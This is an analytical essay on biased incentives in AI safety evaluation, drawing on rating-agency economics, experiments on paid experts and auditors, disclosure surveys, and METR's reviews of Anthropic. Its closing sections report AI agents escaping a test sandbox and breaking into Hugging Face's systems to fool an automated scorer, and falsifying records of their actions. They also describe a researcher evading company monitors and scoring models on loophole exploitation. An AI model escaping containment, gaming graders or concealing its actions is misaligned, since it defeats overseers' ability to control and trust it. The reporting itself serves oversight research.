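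Repeated dealings can make rating inflation worse. In Frenkel (2015), *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, a rating agency wants investors to think it is credible and issuers to think it is lenient. When there are few issuers, the agency can inflate ratings to build a private reputation for leniency among them. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI systems, so an evaluator that loses one of them as a client loses a large part of its market.

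The value of a rater's reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* lists several things it depends on, including fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. For AI, the rarity of disasters may matter most. If the 20% default rate in the earlier calculation were a 0.1% chance of a visible accident, the expected damage to the rater's reputation would fall from 18 to 0.09. Concern for reputation can therefore deter false labels about frequent failures, such as bad code or leaked data, much better than false labels about catastrophe.

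Liability raises s, the share of the harm that the labeller bears, but it cannot make a company pay more than it is worth. A developer worth 100 that causes harm of 1,000 bears at most a tenth of it, which gives s = 0.1 and the lax 10% cut-off from the first example. Compulsory insurance could make more money available. Even without it, the threat can be serious, and Bolton and colleagues cite the downfall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a severe punishment for a certifier. Liability can also make an outside rater too cautious, because the rater earns only a fee while the developer and its customers get most of the benefit of release.

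Customers can exert pressure without going to court. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that bear some of the costs when an AI system they use is unsafe. They pay more for a safer system, and competition among them generally raises the provider's spending on safety. Fines and audits raise it further but reduce the profits from adopting AI. However, customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, and they often know a system's safety only from its label. Journalists could give them better information. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development* (2025) models reporters who monitor developers and tell users what they find, after which users decide whether to adopt the product. This pressure depends on the quality of the reporting and does not protect people harmed by a system they never chose to use.

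### When an adverse label pays

An "unsafe" label costs a developer all of B only if it prevents release. If the developer can still sell the system with stronger safeguards, it loses only what those safeguards cost. Suppose they cost 2, while the label is worth 3 in publicity about the system's power and support for rules that burden rivals. The developer then gains 1 by calling a safe system dangerous. The incentive is weaker if the label drives customers away. A government that labels a foreign competitor's system has even less to lose, because the competitor loses the sales.

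Raters can also profit from being severe. Fulghieri and colleagues (2013) model credit rating agencies that publish ratings issuers didn't request. An unfavourable rating punishes an issuer that refused to pay, which lets the agency charge others more. It also convinces investors that the agency is tough. An AI evaluator could use harsh reviews in the same way, so they don't prove that it is independent.

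### Predictions that evidence can check

Researchers have compared some of these predictions with the record of credit ratings. Bolton and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who found that agencies often adjusted the output of their risk models, usually upwards. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as competition from the agency Fitch grew. Mathis and colleagues report that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA, the top rating, rose over eight years, other things being equal. These findings fit the theory, though honest overconfidence during a housing boom could explain some of them.

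For AI, the theory suggests several patterns to look for, in field experiments on auditors as well as in published records.

| Source of bias | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller's stake | Verdicts on the same evidence change with who pays or who bears the harm | Verdicts stay the same |
| Choice of test | Developers' results cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold | Results fall evenly on both sides |
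| Shopping | Published outside assessments are kinder than unpublished ones, especially where tests are noisy | Both kinds are equally favourable |
| Dependence on few clients | Evaluators that rely on a few developers are more lenient than those with other income | Both groups are equally strict on the same systems |
| Profit from alarm | Developers give more adverse labels when they can still sell the system | Systems of similar danger get the same label either way |

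## Experiments on judges and auditors paid by one side

Theory predicts that labellers' verdicts will favour their own interests even when the evidence stays the same. Researchers have tested this on forensic psychologists and on accountants by giving everyone in a study the same case and varying only whom they worked for. They have also run a larger experiment on pollution auditors in India. None of these people assess AI, but like AI assessors, they grade risk or compliance for clients who care about the grade.

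### The same offenders, scored for opposite sides

Kansas and other American states have had laws that let them confine a sex offender indefinitely after his sentence if they consider him too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defence may each hire experts to score him on standard risk tests. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini studied real trials and found that the prosecution's experts tended to score the same offenders higher than the defence's experts did. As they explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014), lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side, or experts may begin to favour a side once it has hired them.

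Random assignment can separate these explanations. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013), 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists took on what they believed was a paid consultation. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The experts received free training in the tests and $100 for each file they scored. A retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and gave each group a 15-minute talk to match. According to the researchers' project report, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, he also hinted at more paid work. In fact, all the experts scored the same files, and the researchers had assigned each expert's supposed side at random.

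The main test was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits on which a score of 30 or more is usually treated as a sign of danger. On each of the three main files, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The largest gap in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

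This is strong evidence that working for one side caused the gap. It is less clear what about the job mattered, because both groups earned the same fee. The hope of more work, the conversation with the lawyer or a feeling of belonging to a team could each explain it. No expert worked for a neutral client, so the prosecution's experts may have scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. If AI evaluators react the same way, a developer's evaluator would lean towards false clearances and a critic's towards false alarms.

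Murrie stressed that not every expert showed bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. In later surveys, the participants agreed that this bias was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it themselves. Public-sector clinicians suspected private practitioners of bias, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. An evaluator's sincere assurance that clients don't influence its verdicts is therefore weak evidence of its independence.

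The experts also used a more standardised test, the Static-99, and the gap between the sides was smaller on it. Stricter scoring rules may leave less room for bias, though comparing two tests can't establish that.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse and told each, at random, that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Participants then rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100. Among those who used the standard German method, the average was 28 for the victim's side, 24 for the court and 22 for the defence. Across the whole experiment, differences of this size would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for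 statistical significance. Participants working for the defence also put more weight on facts that undermined the allegation, a difference that was only just significant. Because both results are so close to the threshold, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same materials, one by Sauerland and colleagues that found a bias towards the hiring side and one by Arbiyah and colleagues that did not. The German legal standard may have reduced the bias in the 2026 experiment, because it requires an expert to rule out every other explanation before calling an allegation credible. The average rating stayed below 32 in every group. If a strict default does limit the client's influence, requiring AI developers to treat an unresolved danger as real would leave them less room to favour themselves.

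Asking experts to think more carefully has not helped much. Half of the German participants listed the rival explanations in a table and marked how well each piece of evidence fitted each one, but this made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose. Sauerland and colleagues had already tried two other methods, asking participants to consider both sides and giving them alternative scenarios, and neither worked.

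### Rewards for accuracy

A reward for accuracy should reduce a judge's bias towards a client if the bias is deliberate, but it will do less if the judge sincerely believes the slanted verdict. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this problem.

In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that a potential investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors had reason to watch for bias, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from the failed firm Arthur Andersen. But the cases were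 hypothetical and involved no real clients, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice.

The next experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. The buyer and seller negotiated over a company. Each agent gave public advice and then sent the researchers a private valuation, which the client never saw. The researchers asked for an impartial figure and paid a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

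The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some received more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for future business. This made no significant difference to their private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee favoured their side. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that some bias can remain even with payment in advance, which removes the rater's motive to inflate in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings.

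That conclusion is tentative, because only 56 agents took part, fewer than 20 for each type of pay, and an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect. The bonus was also small. The agents had argued for one side before being asked to be neutral, and an AI evaluator that has never advised the developer may find neutrality easier. Accenture is closer to the agents' position, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools.

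A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and the buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Agents who spent a few minutes getting to know their clients erred in the client's favour by $3.5 million on average, compared with $1.4 million for agents who never met them, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The agents also overestimated their own accuracy, with 57% betting that they had come within $1.5 million of the experts when only 25% had.

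### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, require its teams to be recertified every two years, and allow it to be decertified for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors were inventing some of the readings.

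Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly placed half of the plants under a new system that made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
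- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. Theory gives reason to look for the same clustering in developers' test results. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6%. On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings, and the reforms closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

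Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors do not seem to explain the improvement. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A more truthful AI label may have little effect on a developer's conduct if a bad label has no consequences.

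The new system made all its changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Plants could no longer dismiss strict auditors or pay them extra to avoid a bad report. The repeat readings made false figures easier to detect, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy pay contributed separately in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

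The changes may also depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A government that paid AI evaluators from a central fund but never repeated their tests might therefore see much less improvement than Gujarat did.

Moore and colleagues' rewards for accuracy failed to produce neutral valuations. The results from Gujarat may differ because the laboratory agents seem to have believed their valuations, whereas an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. Pay and inspections can deter fabrication more easily than they can correct a sincere bias. The Gujarat reform also took away the client's power to hire and fire auditors, while the laboratory agents continued to work for one side.

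### When the client can choose

In most real markets the client chooses the judge, so the bias may be larger than in an experiment that assigns judges at random. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how a company can fund researchers whose honest views already suit it and then leave them alone. The researchers don't have to distort their findings, because the company selected people who were likely to reach favorable ones anyway.

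The best-known observational evidence comes from medicine. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues as evidence that studies with drug-company support tend to favour those companies. It also cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies with no industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. These comparisons are weaker evidence of biased judgement than the experiments, because the sponsored and unsponsored studies did not examine the same data. A company may pay for research on products it already expects to do well, or withhold disappointing results.

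Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies with credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first plausibly had more business at stake. Both agencies rated the same companies, so the difference did not arise because one agency rated weaker companies, but the agencies may have differed in their methods as well as in who paid them.

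Researchers' beliefs can influence results much as money does. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covers 240 trials and compares those whose researchers favoured a particular therapy with those whose researchers did not. The odds ratio, which measures how much a treatment improves the odds of a good outcome, was 1.31 times as large when the researchers favoured the therapy, with a margin of error from 1.03 to 1.66. For cognitive behavioural therapy the difference was not significant. This evidence is observational too, and researchers may favour a therapy because it works. But it gives some reason to ask about evaluators' income and also about whether they expect AI to be safe or dangerous.

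The standard of proof can also change with the desired answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance when it measured benefits to users' well-being. Its research with outside academics on possible harm to the 2020 American election used a stricter standard. That research found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook. The result had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance, but it was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Such corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so the difference does not prove bias.

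### What carries over to AI

The psychological findings are probably the most relevant to AI, because AI evaluators also have to interpret ambiguous evidence for clients with a known preference. Otzipka and Volbert report that McAuliff and Arter, who studied experts on child witnesses, found bias towards the hiring side especially when the evidence did not clearly point to one conclusion. AI safety tests often produce similarly ambiguous evidence. Forensic psychologists had a scoring manual, but an AI evaluator may have to decide without one whether a target was "hardened".

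The Gujarat remedy is harder to apply to AI. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. Rerunning an AI test would expose an invented or careless score, but it would not show whether the test measured the danger. If the feared event is rare, nobody may ever learn whether a clearance was correct. An outside evaluator also needs the developer's permission to repeat tests on an unreleased model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider this a general problem with technology research, because researchers need data controlled by the companies that regulation might affect.

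There are far fewer leading AI developers than plants in the Gujarat experiment, which had hundreds to divide between two systems. Assigning evaluators at random would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but it would help less if all the evaluators depended on the same few developers. Expertise is also closely tied to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Those authors may be fair, but it could be hard to find qualified people with no ties.

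Companies now also use AI models as assessors, as Anthropic did with Claude. A model earns no fee, so experiments on paid experts can't establish whether it favours its developer. Researchers could give models from several companies the same safety assessment and randomly vary the developer named in it. If Claude gave the assessment a better grade when it named Anthropic, the name would be the cause. If Claude favoured Anthropic's models even with the names removed, the cause might be a familiar writing style or a weakness Claude shares with them.

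Researchers could test human evaluators much as Murrie and colleagues tested forensic experts. They could give many evaluators the same results for one model and tell each, at random, that the client was the developer, a military buyer, a group opposed to the release or a neutral body. A consistent difference between the groups would reveal bias even if the researchers didn't know the right label. It would be hard to find enough qualified evaluators who didn't suspect a trick. Only four of the 108 forensic experts guessed the truth, but Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that he doubted anyone in his field would believe the team again.

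## Surveys of what developers and outsiders report

Until someone runs such an experiment on AI evaluators, the broadest evidence comes from surveys of published evaluations, which cover hundreds of real reports. But developers and outsiders choose what to test and publish, so their reports can differ for reasons other than self-interest.

### What developers leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 17. The remaining 20 came from developers who tested rivals' models as well as their own. The researchers searched developers' websites by hand and looked for peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. They covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate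 speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, which deal with other dangers like biological weapons. The study therefore measures how openly developers report social harms and does not assess whether the labels in their safety frameworks are right.

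The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report scored 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. After adjustment for the year and the type of developer, developers' odds of a higher score were about 9 times lower than outsiders' on the topic with the narrowest gap and more than 100 times lower on the topic with the widest. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

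The researchers' method probably exaggerates this gap. They found outside papers by searching for each topic, so a paper that ignored privacy was unlikely to enter the comparison on privacy, whereas a developer's report that ignored it scored 0. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good its tests were, and they don't show whether outsiders reached harsher verdicts than developers did.

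The decline over time is harder to explain away, because it also appears when the researchers compare a developer's newer reports with its older ones. Meta reported on bias in detail for its models up to Llama 2 but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release, and Google and Anthropic show similar trends. Across all developers, the average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, though the first figure covers only four models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also finds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

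Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee called the environment a touchy subject and said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said developers played down bias in the current political climate. Commercial interest can also increase testing. Interviewees said companies test heavily for toxic content because it could damage their reputation.

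Some gaps in reporting have causes other than commercial interest. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of research staff and a lack of good tests for several topics. Some computing suppliers won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes emissions hard to calculate. Companies may also fear legal trouble if they publish a bad result, and outsiders can't distinguish this fear from a wish to protect sales. If commercial interest were the main cause, non-profit developers should report more than companies do, yet both averaged 0.56 in their release reports, and government developers averaged 0.36. Non-profits did report better on environmental costs, where companies have more to hide, but they also have fewer staff, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commercial interest.

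The researchers' conflict-of-interest statement says that some members of their research coalition, including co-authors, had contributed to models or evaluations in the study, and that they applied the same procedure to all of them. Several work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which also develop models, and one adviser's funders include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Hugging Face scored 0.43 and EleutherAI 0.61, both below the developers' average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But people who evaluate other organisations' models also have an interest in showing that outside evaluation is valuable.

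There is little sign that customers demand better safety information about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted safety-related words in the public information sheets of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. The count depended mainly on who had developed the model, and the model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Counting words is a crude measure, and people who download a free model may care less about safety than a business that pays for one.

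### Publishing the best result

A developer can mislead people with accurate results if it publishes only the good ones. The best-measured example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by performance rather than safety. Visitors type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site's operators let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

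Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every test is fair. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance around the true value, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, the winner may be better, and choosing it is ordinary product development. But readers who see only one score can't tell how much of it is luck. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, private testing raised a developer's best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes against the lower-scoring model.

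Private testing also gives a developer more examples of what the site's visitors ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on Arena data can therefore raise a model's ranking without improving the model as much elsewhere.

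Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the site. They began the study because the site seemed to show their model to voters too rarely. They disclose this, as well as the private versions Cohere tested for the study. They believe their early questions helped prompt the operators to promise, in a policy published in December 2024, to show models to voters at consistent rates, but they say disparities continued afterwards. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model anonymously before release, but they want the operators to limit the number of versions and publish every score.

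The 100-point gain can't be applied to safety labels, which depend on different tests and often on a threshold. But a developer has even more control over its own unpublished safety tests than over a public leaderboard. Nobody can count results that companies keep to themselves, so the evidence is mostly leaks and conspicuous gaps. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality devices. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. These cases show how a company can withhold unwelcome information, but not how often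 AI developers do so.

### Ties between researchers and industry

Outside research is not always independent of the companies either. Bosten and Kleinberg found industry authors on more than a quarter of the language-processing papers they examined, but only 2.68% of the papers had industry authors and no academic ones. Most of the ties were therefore collaborations with academics, who can gain access to data and computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. Bosten and Kleinberg count every such tie as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected anyone's judgement. They found that the conferences they studied did not require authors to declare these conflicts, and suggested adding a checkbox to the submission form.

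In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for industry funding. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because some papers don't list their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies may have a large influence on which questions researchers discuss, but the difference in citations may also arise because companies fund stronger researchers and more expensive experiments.

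Neither study shows that industry ties change researchers' findings. They don't examine whether papers with such ties reach more favourable conclusions, as comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored research in medicine do. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. That would still leave some doubt, because a company may hire people whose views are already moving towards its own.

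Readers can't take company ties into account if they don't know about them. According to Casper and colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, omitted the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta. The article argued that strong regulation should require strong evidence of risk. It later included a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them. Casper and colleagues want governments to do more to uncover AI risks, so they aren't neutral either.

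### Who grades the companies

One of them, David Krueger, was among the seven experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts, all volunteers, considered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores out of 4 of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades.

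The panel had no fee to lose by being strict, but the institute that designed the index is not neutral. It campaigns on the dangers of AI and says it wants the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying in the press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute also invites donations, which an alarming report card may help it attract. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Panellists chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether campaigners marked companies more harshly than the others did.

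The index also partly rewards agreement with the institute's view of the risk. It criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the dangers of advanced AI and advises OpenAI to align its policy positions with its safety commitments. A company that honestly considers the danger small can therefore lose marks for saying so. Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the institute's survey, and three of the four failed. They may have had little to report, or the panel may have missed safety work that they didn't describe. Still, the index seems to draw out some information, since five companies answered the survey for the first time for the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public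 Commitments*.

The choice of topics can reverse the companies' ranking. Reuel and colleagues gave DeepSeek 0.77 and Anthropic 0.51 for social-impact reporting. Both studies' results may be right, because Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail companies published about matters such as bias and emissions, while the other study graded their wider conduct, including their plans for much more powerful AI.

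Rankings that use only test results leave less to the graders' opinions, but the tests may not measure safety. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", summarised by Casper and colleagues, Ren and colleagues found that many tests of AI harmlessness mostly reflected general ability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. More recent rankings are meant to test specific behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a developer can't reach the top by making its model refuse everything.

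The start-up Gray Swan launched another tracker, with 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to get a good score without doing the task in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in text. The two Google results come from different models, so they don't show how safe Google's models are overall. Astra and Argon are among the most powerful models available, so general ability may explain part of their success.

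Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 more tests it developed with Nvidia, but the partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a good score on resisting hidden instructions, where an Nvidia model did worst, failing 94.3% of the time. However, a safety start-up may attract customers by finding alarming weaknesses, and academics can usually publish a surprising failure more easily than a finding that a model behaved as promised. Published outside tests may therefore make AI look more dangerous than it is, even if every result is accurate.

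## Outside reviews of developers' own classifications

An outsider's review of a developer's own claim reveals more than a survey does about whether the developer graded a particular model too leniently. Surveys can't show this because developers and outsiders usually test different things. METR has reviewed the claims in several of Anthropic's reports, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

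### METR on Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its argument, which included five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the verdict but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model may have recognised some of the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it was more confident in the verdict because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

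METR objected more strongly to another of Anthropic's claims, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as those who put it at zero.

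Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey, because people whose answers were too optimistic get no chance to reconsider. Anthropic also told employees in the questionnaire that it would use the survey to help rule the more serious label in or out, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

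METR also thought Anthropic had set the threshold in the wrong place. If AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up dangerously before AI had replaced every researcher.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed evidence from elsewhere. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from those months when it chose the label. METR's review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was more easily satisfied than an outsider would have been. Either commercial interest at Anthropic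 or a stricter standard of proof at METR could explain the difference.

The review did not change the label. METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey and to say that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Under the pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It let METR publish without redactions, which counts in its favour, but readers can't rely on a company always doing so. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that can demand outside reviews of Anthropic's reports had not requested one for the next report, in August.

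In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly resistant to security and monitoring.

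Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

The four companies had no veto over the final report, but METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after a bad result. Companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons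 between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but these practices make the report more likely to be too favorable to the companies than too harsh.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs. These accounts are explanations rather than safety classifications, but a company's view of why its models misbehaved affects how it classifies later models.

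The accounts explain the agents' motives differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also describes this effort to satisfy the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. METR's is less flattering to the models, since deceiving an examiner is worse than looking up the answers. METR also found that the agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI doesn't include concealment among the four patterns of misbehaviour it lists as contributing to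 the incident.

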